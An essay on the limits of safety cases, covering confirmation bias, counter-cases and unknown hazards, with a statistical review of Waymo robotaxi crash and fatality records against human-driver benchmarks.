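One disaster cannot show how common bad safety cases are. The best-known attempt to find out is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight. They examined three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning, judged the frequency of fallacies "significant", and found that the same kinds of mistake recurred. They then turned these mistakes into a checklist for authors and reviewers.

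Three cases is a small sample. Even if all three contained fallacies and Greenwell and colleagues had picked them at random, that would show with 95% confidence only that more than 37% of such safety cases contain fallacies (the cube root of 0.05 is 0.37). The study also doesn't show how much the fallacies matter. A system may be safe even if the argument for it is bad, and an author may reason badly out of haste rather than bias. To tell haste from bias, a researcher could give engineers the same evidence, ask half of them to argue that the system is safe and the other half that it is unsafe, and compare the hazards each group finds.

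Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, states that researchers have shown it to be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. That may be true, but it would also be true of most human judgement. A regulator needs to know how often the bias leads to a wrong decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The failures all arose because the requirements did not cover the hazards properly, often because somebody had misjudged what could go wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers did not deal with a fault in a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed. This indirectly supports Leveson's view that engineers should put more effort into looking for danger.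 It also weakens Ladkin's example, because the crashes, which happened after he wrote, were in an industry that relies heavily on required processes.

It is even less clear whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. Those data offer him little support either, because the series he cites starts in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules came in, so it cannot be used to compare the periods before and after.

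Comparing disaster rates before and after the introduction of safety cases would be almost hopeless anyway. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years and safety cases cut that rate in half. A researcher would need more than 450 years of records from before the change, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Minor injuries are more frequent, but Wilkinson warns that they do not track the risk of a major accident. Changes in technology, management and oil prices would also make it hard to isolate the effect of safety cases.

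Researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions instead. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of earlier studies, written by the consultancy Vectra Group, which found "good support" for the view that the British offshore rules had improved the way companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, writing the safety case was the first time anyone had thought about the operation so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that they were worth the cost. The review's title calls the benefits and disadvantages "perceived". Fifteen years later, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the method.

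Some supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases at the University of York, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, and they add that hardly anyone has tested whether other safety activities work either. This is a fair argument against abolishing safety cases, but it does not help an assessor decide how much confidence a particular case deserves.

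### Looking for reasons why the system is unsafe

Most of the proposed remedies give somebody the job of finding fault. How much this helps depends on how likely that person is to find a fault that is really there. Let u be the doubt before the search and d the chance that the search would expose a false safety claim. If the search finds nothing, the remaining doubt is

u(1 − d) ÷ [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)]

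If the assessor starts with 10% doubt and a search that would expose four out of five false claims finds nothing, the doubt falls to about 2%. If the search would expose only one in five, the doubt falls to about 8%. A signature from someone who has not read the reports, like QinetiQ's on the Nimrod, would expose no false claims, so it should not reduce the doubt at all.

Under Assurance 2.0, developers look for defeaters in their own argument. A counter-case goes further because it is a whole argument that the system is unsafe. One engineer in the *NYTimes* discussion wanted "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and would have trusted safety cases still more if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe.

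There is evidence that these methods find problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on one published case and raised substantial new concerns using both methods. But nobody compared this with an ordinary critical reading by equally skilled people given the same time, so the value of the methods themselves remains unknown. It is also unknown how many problems the reviewers missed, which is what d measures. One could estimate d by planting known flaws in old safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find, though planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones.

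Counter-cases are biased too. A person whose job is to argue that an aircraft is dangerous can always find something to say, so a regulator who believed every counter-case would never approve anything. Somebody still has to weigh the two arguments, and that judgement is as hard to check as the starting confidence was. The hazards found in the process may still be well worth fixing.

An independent assessor has less reason to want the system approved. Wilkinson considers a rigorous challenge from the regulator the main protection against confirmation bias, and he criticises Leveson for paying too little attention to it. He adds that British and Australian regulators had higher status and were better paid than American ones, at least in the past, which suggests that the quality of the assessor matters more than the rule requiring one. The Nimrod's assessor was independent in name only. Nobody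 seems to have measured how much good assessors reduce the number of false claims accepted.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind everyone that they are about managing risk, not assuming safety. Some AI researchers later suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities "reviewed and rejected" risk cases, and that a risk case was meant to replace a safety case, not accompany one.

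*MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the MAA External Audit Panel's audit of the military aviation regulator that Britain set up after the Review, records the ministry's responses. The ministry rejected the name because it thought a new one would cause confusion. It accepted most of the content in principle, including a single, concise document for each aircraft that stays in use throughout the aircraft's life, with more involvement from the people who fly and maintain it. It even accepted Haddon-Cave's definition of a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable.

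Feakins and colleagues are therefore right that Haddon-Cave had one document in mind, not two. But nobody had proposed a separately written argument for danger, so the ministry never tried one, and its decision is not evidence for or against counter-cases. The ministry did adopt other reforms, but the auditors did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent, let alone whether aircraft had become safer. The new definition still requires "confirmation" from authors, so it does little to answer Leveson's criticism.

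### Whether operating data escape the bias

An operating record misled the people working on the Nimrod, so relying on failure counts instead of arguments, as some reliability researchers prefer, doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying also included much less relevant exposure than it seemed to. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so for roughly half of those years the aircraft didn't have the combination of parts that caused the fire.

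A developer who wants a good result can also influence the statistics by choosing the benchmark. A self-driving car with 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles would be 19% safer than the average driver of 1994 and 28% more dangerous than the average driver of 2013, judging by the American death rates in Kalra and Paddock's report. Robotaxi companies and their critics similarly dispute which human drivers make a fair comparison.

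The choice of which events to count matters just as much. If a robotaxi fleet and human drivers each have ten crashes per million miles, the fleet is no safer. But an analyst who excludes three of the fleet's crashes because another driver caused them can report a 30% improvement, unless the same rule also excludes three of the human drivers' crashes. Applying the rule to both is difficult because people usually know much less about the causes of ordinary crashes than a robotaxi company knows about its own.

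Then there is the question of when to stop counting. Suppose that a company's cars and human drivers both have one serious crash per million miles on average. By the rule of three, three million miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the cars are safer. That calculation assumes the company fixed the start and end of the test beforehand. If it may instead announce a result after any crash-free run of three million miles, it will get one sooner or later. The average distance driven by then, in millions of miles, is

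e³ − 1 ≈ 19

A company with 100,000 cars that each drive 25 miles a day would cover that distance in about eight days. The same problem is why Littlewood and Wright object to letting a repaired program retake the same test.

These biases are easier to control than those in a written argument. A regulator can fix the benchmark, the list of events and the end date before the first mile is driven, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. If the company publishes its data, an outsider who dislikes its benchmark can repeat the calculation with another. A reviewer of a safety case cannot examine evidence that its author never looked for.

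Even so, a failure count is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. The contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* who saw no systematic bias among safety case assessors did see one in a rule of the software standard IEC 61508. The rule lets a company reuse existing software as "proven in use" if it has adequate documents of the software's past performance, which the contributor considered a weak requirement. The documents will omit any failure that earlier users did not notice or report, and the company that wants to reuse the software has little reason to investigate.

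## Whether unknown hazards can be bounded without being listed

The Nimrod safety case listed the fire hazard but assessed it wrongly. An unknown hazard is a dangerous situation or behaviour that nobody has identified, so a safety case cannot list it. Koopman defends safety cases but has pressed this objection as hard as any critic. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises industry standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards when driverless cars operate in an open world.

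An argument built on a list of hazards covers only part of this sum:

total risk = risk from listed hazards + risk from everything else

Engineers could analyse every listed hazard perfectly and still know nothing about the unlisted ones, which can easily be left out of the calculation. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, propose an upper limit on the probability of a given harm, found by adding up the contributions of every identified combination of triggering condition, dangerous behaviour and hazardous event. They explicitly assume that the harm can arise only through one of those combinations, which amounts to setting the probability of harm from unidentified combinations to zero.

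Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a developer can test 100% of the scenarios by some measure of coverage and still not know how likely the car is to crash in a randomly chosen scenario.

### Why rare situations may dominate the risk

Koopman expects the remainder to contain a huge number of very unlikely situations, not just a few freak events, and expects their combined risk to be too large to ignore. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares it to a lottery. A million Powerball tickets would probably not include a grand prize, so anyone who learned about the lottery from those tickets would miss its most important outcome. Many of his driving examples combine ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole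 of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then go. If a construction worker is holding up a movable stop sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

The table compares two imaginary worlds in which a car encounters surprises equally often at first. In both, a fleet drives 10 million miles, and its engineers fix every kind of surprise the fleet encounters.

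| | 1,000 kinds, each met once in a million miles | 1 million kinds, each met once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles at first | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds met in 10 million miles | probably all 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Surprises per million miles after the fixes | 0.05 | 990 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the engineers make ten times as many repairs but remove only 1% of the surprises. Koopman, Kane and Black make the same point about fixing rare situations one by one in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). Koopman and Wagner add that finding enough of these situations might cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards supports release.

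Koopman supports his expectation with examples, not a measured distribution. A long list of rare problems can also add up to very little risk. Zhao and colleagues cite IBM faults that would each appear only once in 5,000 years. It would take 1,000 of them to cause as many failures as one fault that appears every five years. To know whether rare problems account for most of the risk, a developer needs to know how often new situations arise and how many of them cause serious harm.

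### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can estimate the first of these figures without naming any of the missing situations. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events

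Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive an estimate of how often the next event will be of a new kind by leaving out one recorded event at a time. The omitted event would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others if its kind appears nowhere else in the record. The estimate is therefore the share of recorded events whose kind occurs only once.

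When this is applied to a test fleet, each mile counts as an event, and "nothing surprising" is by far the most common kind. If the fleet meets 30 kinds of surprise exactly once each in a million miles, the estimate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ new kinds per mile, or about one every 33,000 miles.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that heavy tails do not in themselves prevent this method from working. In the heavy-tailed one of the two imaginary worlds, the fleet would meet about 9,900 kinds exactly once in 10 million miles, which gives an estimate of 990 new kinds per million miles, matching the true figure. In the other world, it would probably meet no kind exactly once, and the estimate would be close to zero. Koopman's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a large remainder, but it does not show that the remainder can't be measured.

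Other researchers have applied the idea to software. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species and estimates the chance that further tests will reveal something new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from situations that a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. It notes that few people had connected such estimates with the risk of deploying these systems.

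### From new kinds to deaths

A new kind of surprise may be harmless. Suppose a regulator allows unknown hazards to cause one death in 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile), which is close to the whole human death rate. With new kinds arriving at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per mile, the share of them that are fatal can be at most

10⁻⁸ ÷ (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 1 in 3,000

If unknown hazards may use up only a tenth of the human rate, the limit is 1 in 30,000.

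To show the 1 in 3,000 by observation, the rule of three requires a developer to encounter 9,000 new kinds of surprise without a death. At 30 per million miles, that takes 300 million miles, slightly more than the RAND calculation requires. The estimate reduces the mileage needed only if the developer has other evidence that very few surprises are fatal, such as a fallback that keeps people safe in situations the car does not recognize.

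The 3 × 10⁻⁵ figure is itself exposure data, and its reliability depends on how the company collects and sorts the events. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes tracking how often surprises occur and using that rate to decide on release. He counts only gaps in what the engineers knew or specified, not ordinary software bugs. He also wants companies to investigate near misses and odd but harmless behaviour, because a company that isn't looking for surprises will record a reassuringly low rate.

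How engineers sort surprises into kinds matters as much. If they count a child in a yellow raincoat and a builder in a yellow vest as the same kind, two kinds seen once become one kind seen twice, and the estimate falls although the car hasn't changed. They make the opposite mistake, and inflate the estimate, if they stop recording a situation once the car can handle it. In the first imaginary world, every kind would then appear in the record exactly once, and the estimate would be about 100 new kinds per million miles instead of 0.05.

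Small samples are another problem. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a guarantee that holds for any distribution, with a typical error of about 1/√n. For a million miles, that is one in 1,000, over 30 times the estimate itself. The error is this large because the guarantee also covers populations in which new kinds turn up constantly. If surprises are rare and independent, a count of 30 would typically vary by only five or six. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with only 15 events, the answers of a language model asked the same question 15 times. Three answers appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 20%, close to the true 21%. One more or one fewer such answer would have made the estimate 27% or 13%.

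Long forecasts are even less stable. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes a naturalist who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. To predict how many new species another two years would bring, Good and Toulmin alternately added and subtracted these numbers, which gives 75. For another four years, their formula multiplies the numbers by successive powers of two, and the last term alone is nearly 200,000 species. A developer can avoid this problem by using the current rate of discovering new kinds of hazard as an upper limit on the later rate, since every discovery leaves fewer kinds to find.

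That limit holds only if future miles resemble past ones. The proof in Chatterjee and colleagues' paper requires independent events from one unchanging distribution, and driving often violates both conditions. Koopman, Kane and Black list surprises that affect many cars at once, including blizzards, clock changes, Halloween costumes and coordinated hacking. A million miles driven in dry summer weather provide no information about surprises in snow. A software update can also make a familiar situation difficult again. Koopman therefore treats a rising surprise rate as a sign that the car has got worse or the world has changed.

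### Published methods for SOTIF's unknown hazardous area

ISO 21448 requires the developer to use statistics-based testing to prove that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The same paper says that the areas in the standard's scenario diagram represent numbers of scenarios, not risk, so a large unknown hazardous area could be less dangerous than a small one. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't provide the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability.

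The most direct method is to count dangerous behaviour whatever its cause. In the needless-braking example, 300,000 hours without a needless stop would bound the rate of such stops from both known and unknown triggers, provided the driving was representative. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways to reduce the driving this takes. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests. The researchers rated the methods using their own judgement, and Continental, a car parts supplier, funded the work.

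In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) separate two sources of doubt. A developer may have missed a whole category of scenario, or may have tested too little of the variation within a known one. They use recorded traffic and simulations to calculate the uncertainty from the second source, and illustrate the method with three types of scenario. Their confidence limits therefore leave out categories that nobody has considered.

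Another approach is to estimate how often accidents will happen from near misses, as Åsljung does in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*. This doesn't require listing the causes or observing any crashes. It works best for hazards that also produce many near misses, such as following too closely. But a car that fails to recognise a fallen power line may drive into one without ever having had a near miss.

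Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, look for unknown triggers directly. Two experts drew a diagram of what they thought made a lidar sensor miss objects, such as reflections or one vehicle hiding another. The researchers used recorded drives to estimate the diagram's probabilities, then picked out scenes that were improbable under the resulting model, including one with cars loaded on a trailer. The experts examined these scenes for causes they had overlooked. If they found none, they attributed the scene to chance, so a hazard they failed to recognise could remain unlisted. The method can identify new hazards but gives no figure for those still unknown.

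### Restricting where the car drives

A developer can reduce the remainder by keeping the car away from places where surprises are common. A shuttle on a fenced site will meet fewer of them than a robotaxi downtown. Suppose half of the fleet's roads produced 25 of the 30 surprises seen only once. Excluding those roads leaves 5 in 500,000 miles, or 10⁻⁵ per mile, and raises the tolerable share of new kinds that are fatal from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000. But if the company chose the roads after seeing where the surprises happened, part of the improvement may be luck, and it needs to drive new miles on the roads it kept to find out.

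An operational design domain is also a list, so it can be incomplete. Koopman asks who or what enforces the limits, and what happens if nobody can fully know the environment. Excluding icy roads doesn't protect a car that cannot detect ice, or one whose engineers thought ice was impossible there. Narrowing the domain can increase exposure to a particular hazard. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice plates sliding off a lorry's roof. A car that may drive itself only in traffic jams, or only behind another vehicle, will spend more of its self-driving time behind lorries.

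### Monitors and fallbacks

An independent monitor can protect against a hazard that nobody foresaw, because it responds to the danger itself, whatever caused it. For example, a separate radar that detects an imminent collision can trigger the brakes whether the object is a van or an animal the designers never considered. The monitor can't protect against dangers it doesn't measure, such as a flooded road that looks clear to the radar.

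An unknown hazard may also cause the monitor and the driving system to fail together. Betschinske and colleagues accept redundancy as a way to reduce testing only after an analysis of shared failures. That analysis requires detailed knowledge of the design, and it can cover only the shared causes that engineers know about.

Stopping, or asking a person for help, is more general still. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that cars will need a way to detect that they are facing a surprise, so that they can stay safe without understanding it. Koopman thinks robotaxis cannot currently manage in general use without remote assistants, and he lists four conditions for relying on them:

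- The car must detect that it needs help, although machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
- The assistant must understand what is happening, including what happened before the call.
- The assistant must have enough time and control to resolve it.
- The assistant must rarely make mistakes, because the car often cannot catch them.

Suppose one new kind of surprise in 100 would kill somebody if the car carried on. To keep the fatal share below 1 in 3,000, the fallback may fail in at most one of every 30 of these dangerous surprises, so each of the four conditions may fail about once in 120. This is a far easier target than a failure rate per mile, and handling 90 dangerous surprises without a failure would support the 1-in-30 limit with 95% confidence. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles on the road to meet 90 of them. A company can stage 90 much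 sooner on a test track, but only ones its engineers have imagined.

There has been some progress on the first condition. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute used learned models to predict what other road users would do, then detected surprising behaviour in events recorded by Waymo's robotaxis. The method covers unexpected behaviour by people better than unexpected objects, and detecting an event in recorded data is easier than responding to it in time.

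A fallback that works for one car may still fail for a fleet. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that puts out all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 cars handle this safely, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time. They may all call the same few assistants, and if they stop where they are, they may block ambulances. Testing the fallback one car at a time would not reveal these problems.

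### Structured hazard analysis

Better analysis can also add hazards to the list before release. Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, engineers ask how harm could result if the controller omits it, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time, stops it too soon or continues it too long. For braking, this produces cases such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or releasing the brakes before the car has stopped. The engineers then look for causes, including miscommunication between parts that all work as designed.

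STPA suits unknown hazards better than a list of broken components because a car has few control actions, and an unforeseen cause often leads to an unsafe action already on the list. For example, "failing to brake for a pedestrian" covers failures caused by raincoats, costumes or anything else that might confuse the camera. Adee and colleagues report that ISO 21448 recommends this kind of exploratory analysis when engineers do not sufficiently understand how the system interacts with its surroundings. To their knowledge, however, STPA cannot quantify those interactions. A developer can therefore use it to identify which behaviours to count on the road, but not to estimate how often they will happen.

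### Watching for surprises after release

Hazards the engineers miss may show up in service, and UL 4600's safety performance indicators are meant to catch them. Koopman and Kane explain in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) that when an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it is tied to is false, even if nobody yet knows why. An indicator can therefore reveal an unknown hazard, provided the hazard affects something the company measures.

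Counting incidents in operation may be a slow way to discover that a safety case is wrong about serious harm. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident would not disprove this claim. Even if the claim is true, there is a 26% chance of two or more incidents in the first 100 million kilometres, but only a 2% chance of four or more, so it would take a fourth incident to provide strong evidence against the claim. If the incidents are deaths, several people may die before the company can be sure that its claim was wrong. Indicators based on near misses or detection failures give an earlier warning, but only of hazards that produce such events.

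A company that discovers an unexpected hazard may not be able to fix it. Koopman cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that when a system is trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, it is hard to work out which new training data would correct unsafe behavior. If retraining fails, the company can either keep the cars away from school buses or accept the risk.

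## What operating records say about earlier safety arguments

Waymo deployed its robotaxis on the basis of a safety case and has since driven them hundreds of millions of miles, so outsiders can now check whether the argument was right. A regulator deciding before release has no such record. Strigini used airliners to illustrate the difference in his reply to Jones. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has statistics showing that most types of large airliner have had few accidents. When it certifies a new type, it still has to judge whether that type will do as well or will be one of the rare types whose crashes kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

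Past records help with that judgement only if they show how often similar arguments have turned out to be true.

### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Before releasing a new version of its driving system, Waymo tests it against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations. It sets out the results in a safety case whose top claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo judges how well the car avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the danger, which is a harder standard than the average driver.

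Waymo uses crash statistics after deployment for "retrospective validation", not to define what counts as safe enough. Waymo does expect good results to build confidence in the safety case, and therefore in its expansion to new areas. After deployment, the public depends on the safety case until enough miles accumulate for this kind of assessment, a delay noted by Scanlon, who helped develop Waymo's benchmarks.

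By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's published percentages and differences imply this total.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small number, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes is about 7.8, still 87% below 58. The comparison covers surface streets only and includes crashes that other drivers caused.

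Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Their judgements were subjective, but they counted the doubtful cases against Waymo.

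They could not do the same for other companies, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage and no federal rule requires companies to do so. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considered the present data system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

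The two studies are good evidence that Waymo's safety case was right about injuries on these streets, but weaker evidence that it would have kept an unsafe car off the road. A reviewer who approves everything will also have a good record if the cars are safe, so an outsider would need to know which versions Waymo's process has rejected, and why.

### What the record proves about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

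News reports and crash filings describe two fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in that period. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, killing someone in a car that then bumped an empty Waymo (Andrew Miller, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, 2026). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then struck and killed him (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025).

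With two events, the rule of three no longer applies, and the 3 becomes 6.3:

6.3 ÷ 271.3 million miles ≈ 2.3 per 100 million miles

This upper bound is more than twice the human death rate. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be a 43% chance of two deaths or fewer over this distance.

Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault. Excluding them lowers the bound to 1.10 per 100 million miles, still just above the human rate, because 271.3 million miles is slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it would have made up the difference within days. But an analyst who excludes deaths that Waymo's cars did not cause must do the same for human drivers. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need about 550 million miles. In August 2026, after the June cut-off, a man in Dallas died when a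 car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The national death rate is also a poor match for a count of robotaxis in fatal crashes, because a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but involves two drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and the chance of two or fewer is about 6%. Waymo's upper bound of 2.3 is just above that rate. The comparison is rough because the study ended in 2024 and did not include Atlanta, but it suggests that Waymo's cars are probably in fewer fatal crashes per mile than the average human driver.

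A firm answer will require much more driving. If fatal crashes continue at two per 271 million miles, the upper bound will fall below 1.09 only after the fleet has driven about 2.5 billion miles. The introduction to the Center for Auto Safety's 2025 interview *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* put the shortfall at "about a billion miles".

Waymo uses argument to fill the gap in its evidence about fatal crashes. Its software is designed not to speed and does not get drunk or distracted, which removes several leading causes of these crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a low death rate plausible, but reconstructions of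 human crashes cannot include the kinds that only a robotaxi would cause.

### Koopman's objections and Waymo's replies

Koopman accepts comparisons with human drivers but objects to settling the question of safety with net crash statistics. He expects it will take years to learn how those statistics turn out "at scale".

Waymo's software keeps changing, and each update may invalidate the experience gathered before it. Waymo replies that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool data from different versions and manufacturers. Dividing the miles by version would leave too few for statistical comparisons, and the company relies on its safety case to judge each new release.

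Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about eight crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance, but Waymo's count did not rise. It may rise later, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports that can arrive after publication. Still, three months of driving is enough to notice if a new version causes serious injuries as often as human drivers do, though far too little to do the same for deaths. Even if nobody died in those 50 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

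Koopman also doubts that good results will carry over to new cities and larger fleets, and in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* expects "a fresh batch of challenges" with every tenfold increase in fleet size. Waymo points to Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in their first 5.4 million miles. The cars had no serious-injury crashes, but average human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 over the same distance, so they would have a 30% chance of also having none.

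Waymo now reports large reductions in injury crashes in five areas. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for predicting from past successes implies that an observer who began with no opinion should give the next area a 6 in 7 chance of a similar result, provided it resembles the first five. Waymo acknowledges that none of the five gets much snow, so the estimate may not apply to a snowy area.

In San Francisco, the human benchmark varies widely with the method used. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. The rates for Waymo's cars also differ, at 0.67 and 0.31 respectively, partly because Teoh and colleagues excluded minor incidents. The reduction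 is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by theirs. The comparison least favourable to Waymo uses the higher rate for its cars and the lower rate for humans, and it still shows a 47% reduction.

Researchers at Hunter College in New York and the campaign group Open Plans used a different benchmark and found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hail cars, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. The comparison used 16 crashes in the New York fleet and three of Waymo's, including the San Francisco crash in which the Waymo was empty and waiting at a light. With only three Waymo crashes, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4, even if the New York rate were exact, so the study cannot show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous. Waymo's 95% figure also does not show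 that its cars are safer than professional drivers, because the company has found no public data good enough for that comparison.

Koopman would prefer a careful and competent driver as the benchmark. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo argued that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman replied in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, because children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby. This objection also applies to the safety case, since Waymo uses the same model to decide whether its software is ready.

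Empty cars are a further problem, because nobody inside them can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Six of the empty cars' crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had involved these outcomes as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the reduction compared with human drivers about 66% instead of 75%. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by the same 82%. Empty cars therefore explain part of the improvement but not most of it.

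Critics also worry that robotaxis brake or stop unexpectedly and cause other people to crash. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, though Waymo has 48% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Both comparisons leave out crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi, such as when one car swerves around it and hits another.

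### Failures that barely affect the crash rate

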